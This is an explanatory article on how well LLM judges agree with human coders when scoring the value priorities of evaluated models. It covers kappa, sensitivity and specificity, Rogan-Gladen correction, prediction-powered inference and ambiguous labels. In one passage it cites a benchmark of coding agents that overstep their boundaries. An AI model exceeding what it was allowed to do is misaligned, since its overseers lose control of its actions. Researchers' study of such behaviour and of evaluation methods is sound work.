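# What agreement between an AI judge and human coders shows about the value priorities of the models it judges

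## What does a judge's correlation with human coders measure?

An LLM judge is a large language model that labels or scores text written by another model. Researchers use judges because reading thousands of replies by hand is slow and costly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name. It also reported the finding usually used to defend the practice, that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

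Some researchers now use judges to study a model's value priorities, its tendency to favour one value over another when the two conflict. They write value-conflict prompts, requests that no reply can fully meet without favouring one of the two values. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to remove a wasp nest without professional help, where helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 such prompts. In one, a user about to meet the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

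The evaluated models are the ones that answer these prompts, and the judge codes each answer. The judge may label the value that prevailed or give a score. Che and Wu's judge scores each of the two values from 0 to 100 for how well the answer preserved it, and the difference between the scores shows which value prevailed and by how much. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues use a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it).

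Researchers defend a judge's coding by having people code a sample of the same replies and reporting how well the judge matches them. In a typical example, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the judge, GPT-4o, scored 14,800 replies from ten models. Three students rated 150 of the replies, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.75, compared with 0.76 among the students. The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that researchers have adopted judges faster than they have examined them. Researchers studying value priorities should examine what a correlation like 0.75 shows about the ten models.

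### The measures, on one small example

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 prompts, in which harm avoidance conflicts with user autonomy. In one prompt, an adult hiker asks for a solo winter route over a pass with an avalanche warning and wants no safety lecture. The judge labels a reply 0 if it favours autonomy, for example by giving the route as asked, and 1 if it favours harm avoidance, for example by refusing or offering only a valley path.

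Human coders then label 200 of the replies without seeing the judge's labels. Those 200 replies are the validation set, and the coders' labels are the human reference labels. Assume for the moment that the coders have settled on one correct label for each reply. The results might look like this:

| | Humans: 1 (harm avoidance) | Humans: 0 (autonomy) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: 1 | 108 | 20 |
| Judge: 0 | 12 | 60 |

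Percent agreement is the share of replies that get the same label from both, here 168 of 200, or 84%.

Cohen's kappa corrects that share for the agreement expected by chance. The judge used label 1 for 64% of the replies and the humans used it for 60%. Two raters who labeled replies at random in those proportions would agree on 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 52.8% of them. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, which here is (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

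Sensitivity is the judge's rate of correct labels on replies where harm avoidance really prevailed, 108 of 120, or 0.90. Specificity is its rate of correct labels on the other replies, 60 of 80, or 0.75. Youden's J is their sum minus one, here 0.65. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose labels are unrelated to the correct ones has a J of 0.

Correlations are mostly used for scores. Pearson's correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight-line relation to the human scores. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the replies counts. If humans score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6, Pearson's correlation is 0.96 and Spearman's is 1. The two are equal when the labels are 0 and 1, and both are 0.66 for the table above.

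Researchers often report only one of these numbers, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives more detail. Its judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies, of which the humans had labeled 112 unsafe and 88 safe. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were unsafe replies that the judge labeled safe. From those counts, the judge's sensitivity to unsafe replies is 0.88, its specificity 0.99, its J 0.87 and its kappa 0.86. Neither the 93% nor the kappa alone would show that nearly all the errors run in one direction.

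### Two good figures that mislead

Suppose that harm avoidance prevails in 900 of model A's 1,000 replies, and that the judge gives every reply label 1. It still agrees with the humans 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0, so J is also 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that in safety evaluations, where violations are rare, a judge can get high accuracy just by predicting the common label.

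Smaller gaps between percent agreement and kappa occur in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found a median agreement of 83% between judges and experts across 13 studies, and describes one dataset where 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a wider gap with 21 judges on a standard benchmark, where 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

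Reporting kappa alone is not enough, because kappa depends on how common each label is. A fairly good judge, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.90, has a kappa of 0.85 if harm avoidance prevails in half the replies. If harm avoidance prevails in 98% of them, the same judge with the same error rates has a kappa of about 0.40, although its raw agreement rises slightly, from 92.5% to 94.9%. J is 0.85 in both cases. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) conclude in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa values from different studies allow only rough comparison.

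*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports that one judge reached a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and about −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. It attributes the low values largely to skew, since almost no runs contained a violation and raw agreement was high. That is plausible, but a judge that missed all the rare violations would also have a kappa near zero, so kappa alone cannot distinguish a decent judge on skewed data from a bad one. Sensitivity and specificity can, provided the validation set has enough examples of the rare label.

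The choice of measure can also change which judge a researcher picks. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on a set in which 8.3% of replies were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other replies, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but the first has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. Collot and colleagues argue that the first is the better judge for someone who wants to know how often a model misbehaves.

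A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with human coders' scores without ever matching them. Suppose humans score each reply from 1 to 5 for how strongly it favours harm avoidance, on a scale that goes up to 6, and the judge always scores one point higher. The correlation is exactly 1, although the judge and the humans never give the same score. Adding a constant to all the judge's scores doesn't change the correlation, and neither does multiplying them by a positive number. In medicine, Bland and Altman warned long ago in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* that using correlation to compare two instruments is misleading.

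*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of how often this matters for real judges. In the study, 54 models and three experts graded the same answers to factual questions. Thirty-six of the models correlated with the experts at 0.80 or better, but only 27 of those also had a kappa in or above the range of the experts' agreement with one another. So a quarter of the judges that would have passed a correlation test fell short on actual agreement, even though the task had reference answers to check against, which value coding lacks.

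The shift matters especially for value priorities, because they are inferred by comparing two scores. Suppose the judge gives each reply the same autonomy score as the human coders but a harm avoidance score one point higher. Its correlation with the humans is 1 on both values, yet it can get the priority between them wrong. It rates replies that the humans consider balanced as favouring harm avoidance, and replies that the humans score one point higher on autonomy as balanced.

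Zhang, Xiao and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each of ten values and then averaged the results. They also subtracted each model's mean score, which removes a judge's general leniency towards one model but not leniency towards one value. The average of 0.75 is therefore not evidence against GPT-4o scoring one value too high by a constant amount. Nothing suggests that it has such a bias, and the bias would cancel out wherever they compare the same value under two conditions that the judge scored in the same way. The sample was also small, with an average of about 30 rated replies per value if each of the 150 replies was rated for the two values in conflict.

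*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found a lean of this kind when it used a model to code which values people mentioned in describing the AI they wanted. The model's kappa with a human coder was 0.55, higher than the 0.49 between two humans, but the model assigned codes more liberally than the human did, so its counts were systematically higher.

### Single replies and whole models

All the figures so far describe item-level agreement, which is how well the judge and the humans match on single replies. System-level agreement is how well they match on the ranking of whole models. Suppose twelve models answer the 1,000 prompts and are ranked by how often harm avoidance prevailed, once using the humans' labels and once using the judge's. The usual measure of agreement between the two rankings is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is based on how many pairs of models they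 put in the same order. Twelve models make 66 pairs. If the rankings order 60 pairs the same way and 6 the opposite way, tau is (60 − 6) / 66, or 0.82.

A judge can agree poorly with humans on individual items and still rank the models much as humans do. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-decide 4,000 contests between chatbots in which a user had already voted for the better answer. The votes were about quality rather than values, but the arithmetic is the same. Every judge had poor item-level agreement with the users, with a median kappa of 0.22. Two judges still ranked the nine chatbots in close to the human order (a tau of 0.89), and one of those two had a kappa of just 0.30. At the other extreme, one judge's ranking was nearly unrelated to the human one (a tau of 0.17).

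When a paper reports that its judge "correlates at 0.9 with humans", a reader has to find out whether the correlation was calculated across replies or across models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) calculates it across the candidate answers to each query, then averages over queries. A high correlation across models is easier to get when the models differ a lot. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which deals with search engines, points out that adding systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

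### What people conclude from the labels

Once the judge has labelled everything, researchers draw conclusions of very different strength. In the running example they go roughly like this, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. This reply favoured harm avoidance.
2. Model A favours harm avoidance in 62% of these conflicts.
3. Model A puts harm avoidance above autonomy.
4. Model A does so more than model B.
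5. Model A ranks third of twelve models on harm avoidance.
6. Training changed model A's priority.
7. Model A has this priority outside the test, with real users and other kinds of request.

Published findings are usually well down this list. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report that Claude models consistently prioritise ethical responsibility, that Gemini models emphasise emotional depth, and that OpenAI's models and Grok favour efficiency. These findings compare models and present the differences as stable traits. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues report that models under pressure prioritise security more and pleasure less. This is a claim about change, but the change is caused by the prompt, not by training.

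An item-level validation figure directly supports only claims about whether a particular reply favoured harm avoidance. In the table above, a label of 1 was right in 108 of 128 cases and a label of 0 in 60 of 72, so either label is right about five times in six. Every other claim requires further information. The accuracy of the 62% figure depends on whether the judge's errors in the two directions cancel, and the comparison with model B depends on whether the judge makes the same errors on both models.

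Even for a single reply, agreement with humans validates only the judgment the humans checked. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) infers a model's values from its choices in 50 clinical dilemmas. A second model identifies which option the first one chose, and it matched a human reviewer on all 50 sampled replies. That match validates the identification of the chosen option. Inferring a value from that option depends on tags that mark which values each option promotes or violates, and when eight physicians tagged the cases afresh, they agreed with the original tags only 70% of the time.

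The figure also covers only replies like those in the validation set. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one human rater checked the automated labels on replies from three frontier models, with a kappa of 0.57. The paper states that this check does not directly validate the labels for the ten open-weight models also in the study. The 150 replies that the students rated for Zhang, Xiao and colleagues came from only six of that study's ten models, so applying the 0.75 to the other four is an extrapolation. In the running example, if all 200 validated replies came from model A, the 84% would apply only to the judge's labels for model A, and no human would have checked the labels for model B.

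## If the judge agrees with humans, are its percentages right?

The judge's percentages are usually not exactly right, and sometimes the error is large enough to reverse a finding. High agreement with human coders means that the judge makes few mistakes, but its mistakes in one direction may still outnumber those in the other.

### From the true share to the judged share

The true share, t, is the fraction of replies in which harm avoidance really prevailed, and the judged share, p, is the fraction that the judge labels that way. For example, if a model favours harm avoidance in 200 of 1,000 replies, a judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.85 correctly labels 95% of those 200, or 190. It also mislabels 15% of the other 800, or 120, as favouring harm avoidance when they really favoured autonomy. The judge therefore labels 310 replies as favouring harm avoidance, so the judged share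 is 0.31 when the true share is 0.20.

The same reasoning works for any judge:

p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

For this judge, that comes to p = 0.15 + 0.80 × t, where 0.80 is Youden's J.

| True share | Judged share |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 |

Low shares come out too high because most of the replies are then autonomy replies, which this judge often gets wrong. At 0.75 the two kinds of mistake balance, and above that the judged share is slightly too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general balancing point as (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates (here 0.15 / 0.20). They also simulated a somewhat worse judge, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, on 1,000 items at a time. At all but a few values of the true share, the usual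 95% confidence interval around the judged share almost never contained the true one. A larger sample would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

### Reversing a priority within one model

In the row for 0.45, autonomy prevails in 55% of the replies, but the judge finds that harm avoidance prevails in 51%. A researcher who relied on the judge would report the wrong value as the model's priority. Yet the judge labels 89.5% of these replies correctly and has a kappa of 0.79, which most papers would present as a successful validation.

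The reversal happens because the judge is better at recognising one value than the other. When the true share is exactly one half, the judged share is off by half the difference between sensitivity and specificity, here five points. A judge with 0.90 for both would report 0.46 instead of 0.45, which understates the lead but still ranks the right value first. The judge with unequal accuracy ranks the wrong value first whenever the true share is between about 0.44 and 0.50.

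Some judges err mostly in one direction. When the judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* made an error, it was almost always by labelling an unsafe reply safe. With that judge's error rates, a model that was unsafe in 50% to 56% of its replies would appear to be safe in most of them.

Percent agreement still limits the error in the judged share, which can't differ from the true share on any set of replies by more than the rate of disagreement. If agreement is 90%, a judged share above 60% means that harm avoidance prevailed in most of the replies. In the running example, agreement was 84%, so the judged share would have to exceed 66% to show this, and model A's was only 62%. This is a worst-case bound that ignores sampling error, but a reader can apply it to any paper that reports percent agreement on a random sample of the same model's replies.

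### Why correlation cannot reveal the problem

The formula for p is linear, so if the judge has the same error rates for every model, its judged shares correlate perfectly with the true shares across models, even though nearly all the judged shares are wrong. The offset (0.15) and scale (0.80) don't affect the correlation, but they can move a share from one side of one half to the other.

A judge's mistakes lower a correlation across single replies, but their direction hardly affects it. Swapping the two error rates gives a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. With a true share of 0.45, the original judge's labels correlate with the correct ones at 0.80 and the swapped judge's at 0.81. The original judge reports a share of 0.51 and the swapped one 0.41. The correlations alone give no reason to expect that one judge would report a share above half and the other a share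 below it.

### How far apart real judges are

In an early demonstration, *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 models mark the answers of nine others to 400 trivia questions. They deliberately chose an easy task, on which individual humans matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Even the judges that agreed best with humans, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, gave scores up to five points away from the human ones. Thakur and colleagues compare a judge with a consistent bias to a very strict teacher, who marks everyone down but may still rank the class correctly. Those judges are now out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern.

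*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) tested 12 AI systems on German law exam cases. Six AI judges graded the same solutions out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. Grades from the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with human grades on solutions written by people. The other five judges ranked the 12 systems in much the same order as the main judge, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But the average pass rate was 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 88% with Qwen3.5-397B. Llama-4's average score was a pass from the Qwen judge (52) but a fail from each of the other five (29 to 38).

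Nagl and colleagues then corrected for each judge's average difference from the human graders. The pass rates moved closer together but still ranged from 46% to 62%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the pass rate fell from 74% to 46%. That is a large adjustment to base on a validation set of 45 solutions, and its accuracy depends on the human grades for those solutions.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports similar evidence on judgments closer to values. Humans and an AI judge rated replies tailored to a user's values, and both put the experimental conditions in the same order. The judge agreed with individual humans about twice as well as the humans agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.21 against 0.10), which meets the usual standard. Yet its ratings were lower on average, at 3.75 out of 5 compared with 4.01 for the humans.

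### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, the formula can be run backwards. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test gives a misleading picture of how common a disease is. It has two steps:

1. Subtract the label-1 replies that the judge would produce even if harm avoidance never prevailed, which is 1 − specificity.
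2. Divide what is left by J.

For the judged share of 0.31, this gives (0.31 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.20, the true share. For 0.51 it gives 0.45, which puts autonomy back in first place. The method corrects the share but does not show which replies the judge mislabelled.

In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the validation set. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the corrected share instead of the raw one, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the limited number of replies judged and the limited number labelled by humans. They tested this on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. However, the intervals were wide, spanning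 18 to 27 percentage points.

Much of that width comes from dividing by J, which magnifies every error in the numerator. A one-point error in the judged share becomes an error of 1.25 points in the corrected share when J is 0.80, and five points when J is 0.20. The number of labels needed to keep the interval equally narrow grows roughly with 1/J², and the correction is impossible when J is zero.

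In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers to biology questions with a J of only about 0.09, so the Rogan-Gladen interval for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. Fiedler also cites a 2003 result by Matthias Greiner that the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one. Correction removes systematic error but adds random error, and with a poor judge or few labels, the added error may be larger than the error removed.

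### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judged share without using the error rates. It calculates the judged share minus the human share on a random sample of the model's own replies, then subtracts that difference from the judged share of the remaining replies.

Suppose all 200 replies in the running example's validation set are a random sample of model A's 1,000 replies. The humans gave label 1 to 60% of them and the judge gave it to 64%, so the judge's percentage is four points too high. If the judge gave label 1 to 62% of the remaining 800, the PPI estimate is 62 − 4 = 58%.

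PPI++, introduced by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human share on the sample + λ × (judged share of the rest − judged share of the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is just the human share. Researchers can use the data to calculate the λ that makes the estimate most precise. This value is higher when the judge's labels closely track the human ones and when there are many replies without human labels. In the example it is about 0.54, which gives 0.60 + 0.54 × (0.62 − 0.64), or 59%.

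As J falls towards zero, so does the best λ, and PPI++ relies increasingly on the human labels. A useless judge therefore wastes money but does little damage to the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) says the method's main strength is that it uses the predictions without treating them as the truth, so the result is valid even when the predictions are poor.

The estimates for model A can now be compared, with approximate 95% intervals from the standard formulas:

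| Method | Share favouring harm avoidance | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 800 replies | 62% | 59–65% |
| Humans alone, 200 replies | 60% | 53–67% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 57% | 48–66% |
| PPI | 58% | 52–64% |
| PPI++ | 59% | 53–64% |

The judge-only interval is the narrowest because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. The Rogan-Gladen interval is the widest and the only one that includes 50%, so a researcher using it could not say which value model A puts first. Rogan-Gladen uses the 200 human labels only to estimate error rates, even though they are also a direct sample of model A's behaviour. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with a random validation sample PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the samples are large. They also showed that for two-valued labels, no method can be more precise than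 PPI++ with the best λ without further assumptions.

The gain over human labels alone is modest. In the example, adding 800 judged replies with PPI++ improves the estimate about as much as having humans label another 110. With Rogan-Gladen, adding the judge can make the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues worked out when the method beats estimating the share directly from the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even with an unlimited supply of judged replies. If both are 0.90, the method is better only when the true share is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

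### What each correction assumes

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the validation set as on the replies being measured, but it allows the true share to differ between the two. PPI++ assumes that the validation set is a random sample of those replies, so the true share has to match as well.

For the earlier judge, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.85, the judged share is 55% on a validation set in which harm avoidance prevailed half the time, so PPI subtracts five points. If another model's true share is 20%, its judged share is 31%, and PPI lowers that to 26%, which is still too high. Rogan-Gladen gives 20%. Researchers often build a validation set once and reuse it, so Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen.

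They also suggest choosing the mix of replies in the validation set that makes the interval shortest. After a small pilot, researchers would label more of whichever kind of reply contributes more uncertainty. For a judged share of 0.31 and the error rates above, this rule gives nearly four autonomy replies for every harm avoidance reply. This works for Rogan-Gladen, but the resulting set is no longer a random sample, so ordinary PPI++ would give a biased estimate.

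The assumption behind Rogan-Gladen can fail too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's error rates may change with a reply's length, its style or the type of prompt. Error rates measured on one model may not hold for another, which is a serious problem when comparing models. For a percentage about a single model, it is safer to label a random sample of that model's own replies and use PPI++, because the researcher can guarantee PPI++'s assumption by how they draw the sample.

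Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, and both are simplest with two labels. Many value studies need more, for example a third label for replies that favour neither value. Lee and colleagues extend Rogan-Gladen to more labels by replacing the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each label to each kind of reply. In a simulation with six ordered grades, the judge overused the middle ones, reporting 312 cases of "weak accept" when there were 250. The correction reduced that count to 265 but added random variation. But three labels require six error rates, and a seven-point scale like the one Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used requires 42. Researchers could rarely estimate that many from a few hundred human labels.

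### Ranking several values

Researchers often want to know more than which of two values comes first. Suppose they test how often model A puts harm avoidance, honesty and fairness above user autonomy, using a separate set of 1,000 prompts for each, and rank the three values by the results. The judge might be too quick to see harm avoidance, because any warning in a reply looks like caution, and too slow to see honesty, because a tactful correction is easy to miss:

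| Value in conflict with autonomy | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Judged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fairness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Harm avoidance | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The judge labels about 90% of the replies correctly for each value, and J is 0.80 every time, but the ranking based on its labels is the exact reverse of the true one. If a paper reported a single accuracy of 90% for all 3,000 replies, that figure would be correct but would not show that the ranking was reversed.

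Correcting with pooled error rates doesn't help, because Rogan-Gladen then subtracts the same number from all three judged shares and divides the results by the same J, which leaves their order unchanged. The researcher needs sensitivity and specificity for each pair of values, or a random labelled sample for each pair if they use PPI++. The same holds for methods that combine many pairs into one ranking, such as the Bradley-Terry model, which infers a strength for each value from its wins and losses.

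Some researchers report more than a single accuracy. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tests how well models judge whether content in 14 languages is appropriate. It reports accuracy by topic and also separately for appropriate and inappropriate content, which in effect gives sensitivity and specificity.

The obstacle is that there are too few human labels. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues studied 12 pairs of conflicting values, such as power against universalism. Spread evenly, their 150 human-rated replies would come to about 12 per pair. Their judge gives scores instead of two labels, but 12 replies are still far too few to tell whether it favours one value in a pair. Even 50 replies of each kind per pair, or 1,200 in all, would leave a specificity of 0.85 uncertain by about ten points either way. With that many labels, a researcher could detect a large lean towards one value, but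 could not rank values whose shares are only a few points apart.

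## What does agreement mean when human coders disagree about which value won?

Although the human labels have counted as correct so far, many replies to value-conflict prompts have no single correct label, and careful coders disagree about them. The researcher then has to combine the coders' labels into one before comparing it with the judge's, so the agreement figure partly reflects how the researcher combined them.

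### Replies that fit more than one label

A reply to the hiker who wants a solo winter route over a pass with an avalanche warning might give the full route and also explain how to test the snow, which serves both autonomy and harm avoidance. It might only ask which country the hiker is in, which serves neither. Or it might tell the hiker that the decision is theirs but describe only the valley path, so that the wording favours autonomy while the advice itself favours harm avoidance.

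Coders can also interpret the same definition of a value differently. Che and Wu define autonomy as preserving user agency and informed choice. A coder who stresses agency will say that an avalanche warning the user didn't want goes against autonomy, while one who stresses informed choice may say it supports autonomy.

Coders may not even agree that two values conflict. For *RoleCDE* (2026), a benchmark of role-playing models, four people with different professional backgrounds rated how strongly the values conflicted in 7,957 groups of dilemmas. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 to 0.72, and the paper attributes part of their disagreement to their backgrounds.

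Human coders agree more closely on some value-coding tasks. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people coded which values appeared in 240 texts by GPT-4o and what stance each text took towards them, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.81. They judged each value separately, which is probably easier than deciding which of two values prevailed.

### Carelessness and ambiguity

Coders may disagree because one of them overlooked the last line of a reply, which is a mistake, or because they read the whole reply and weighed it differently, which is not. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate these cases by what a person would consistently endorse when working carefully. One way to apply this is to have coders label the disputed replies again without seeing the earlier labels. This should remove most of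 the mistakes and leave the disagreements that come from real ambiguity.

Adding coders and taking a majority vote helps correct accidental mistakes, because independent mistakes tend to cancel. But when a reply is ambiguous, the vote shows only which reading more coders chose.

It can be hard to tell from labels alone whether coders disagree because a text has two plausible readings or because one of them made a mistake. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had 12 people pick the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts from a list of ten, with two people to each text. The two chose the same value for only 62% of the texts (a kappa of 0.58). Two models had already agreed on a label for each text, and in 339 of the 376 disputed cases one of the two people chose that label. The paper takes this as a sign that many texts have a plausible second reading, but the result would look the same if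 one person in each pair had made a mistake. More coders per text would help distinguish these explanations, because mistakes should be spread across the other nine values, while a plausible second reading should lead several coders to the same value.

### How forced choices can favour the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues call a rating indeterminate when a person could reasonably give more than one answer. Most validation studies hide this by using forced choice, in which the coder must pick one label. A study can instead ask for a response set, which contains every label the coder considers reasonable. If the labels are 0 and 1, a coder may think that only 0 fits, only 1 fits, or both fit, but a forced choice records just a 0 or a 1.

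Suppose that out of 100 replies, 40 fit only harm avoidance, 30 fit only autonomy and 30 fit either. When forced to choose, the coders label all 30 ambiguous replies as autonomy, because the model gave the route. Judge P does the same but mislabels ten of the clear replies. Judge Q labels every clear reply correctly but labels the 30 ambiguous replies as harm avoidance, because they contain warnings.

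| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the coders' forced choice | 90% | 70% |
| Gives a label the coders consider reasonable | 90% | 100% |

A researcher using forced choice would pick P, and one using response sets would pick Q. The coders in this example always agreed with each other, so checking their agreement would not have revealed the ambiguity. The choice also affects the result. Q labels harm avoidance as the winning value in 70% of the replies, and the coders do so in 40%. Both figures are defensible because harm avoidance is the only reasonable label for 40 replies and a reasonable label for 70. Prediction-powered inference would move Q's 70% to 40%, because it treats the coders' forced choices as the truth.

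When several people code each reply, researchers also have to choose how to combine the labels. A majority vote treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous decision. Researchers can instead keep the share of coders who chose each label, or the share who considered each label reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues proved that this choice can change how judges rank.

They tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as judges. They selected a judge by each measure of agreement, then checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected with standard forced-choice measures performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported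 a 34% gap with five judges on toxicity alone.

The gap arises because judges and people resolve ambiguity differently. For the task of rating whether summaries were fluent, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that rated a summary not fluent would also have accepted a fluent rating. The estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. On the same task, choosing a judge by one common measure meant using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

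These results show that the problem can be large, but not how large it is in value coding. None of the tasks concerned value priorities, and the judges are now old models. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the response sets, varying how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The 31% is a worst case, and on one task choosing by kappa still gave the best judge.

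They first recommend giving coders a clearly defined option for ambiguous cases. In value coding, that could mean adding "both" and "neither". Where this isn't possible, they recommend asking coders for response sets, meaning every label they find acceptable, and comparing the judge with the share of people who accepted each label. If a forced-choice dataset already exists, collecting both forced-choice answers and response sets for a small extra sample recovers most of the benefit.

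Some value studies already have judges name a set of values rather than a single one. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has a judge list the values in a message, and notes that people may reasonably disagree about which are present. In a human check of 100 judgments, the lists overlapped about as much as two five-value lists that share three or four values.

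### What happens when researchers drop disputed replies

In the running example, the coders settled on one label for each of the 200 replies. Suppose that two coders first worked separately, disagreed on 50 replies and settled those by discussion. The judge's 84% agreement might break down like this:

| Replies | Number | Judge agrees | Kappa | Harm avoidance prevailed (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
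| All | 200 | 84% | 0.66 | 60% |
| Coders agreed at first | 150 | 92% | 0.82 | 67% |
| Coders disagreed at first | 50 | 60% | 0.21 | 40% |

A researcher who dropped the 50 disputed replies could report 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.82, but the judge would be no better. It would still have to label all of model A's 1,000 replies, including about 250 that are as hard as the disputed ones, and on these its labels are not much better than chance. Dropping the disputed replies also raises the share that the human coders assigned to harm avoidance by seven points, because they more often settled the disputed replies in favour of autonomy.

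Real data can show a similar pattern. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, the judge's two-way labels matched the human label 93% of the time. The paper reports that the judge did worse when fewer of the five agreed.

### Three judges and one rulebook

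In their stress test of model specifications, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether 5,000 replies from OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each judge rated each reply as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to three or more raters, was 0.42.

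Claude and o3 agreed least. Claude flagged 48% of the replies as a problem and o3 flagged 36%, but Claude wasn't simply stricter. The figures imply that about 23% of replies got a flag from Claude but not o3, and about 10% got one from o3 but not Claude.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they examined to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversight. In one case, a user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 rated the reply compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude rated it non-compliant because it left out two well-established theories.

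The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judgments. They counted "ambiguous" as a flag and usually took a majority vote. By that method, all five replies were flagged on 9.7% of the prompts where OpenAI's five models differed most. The figure was 49.4% when a flag from any one judge was enough.

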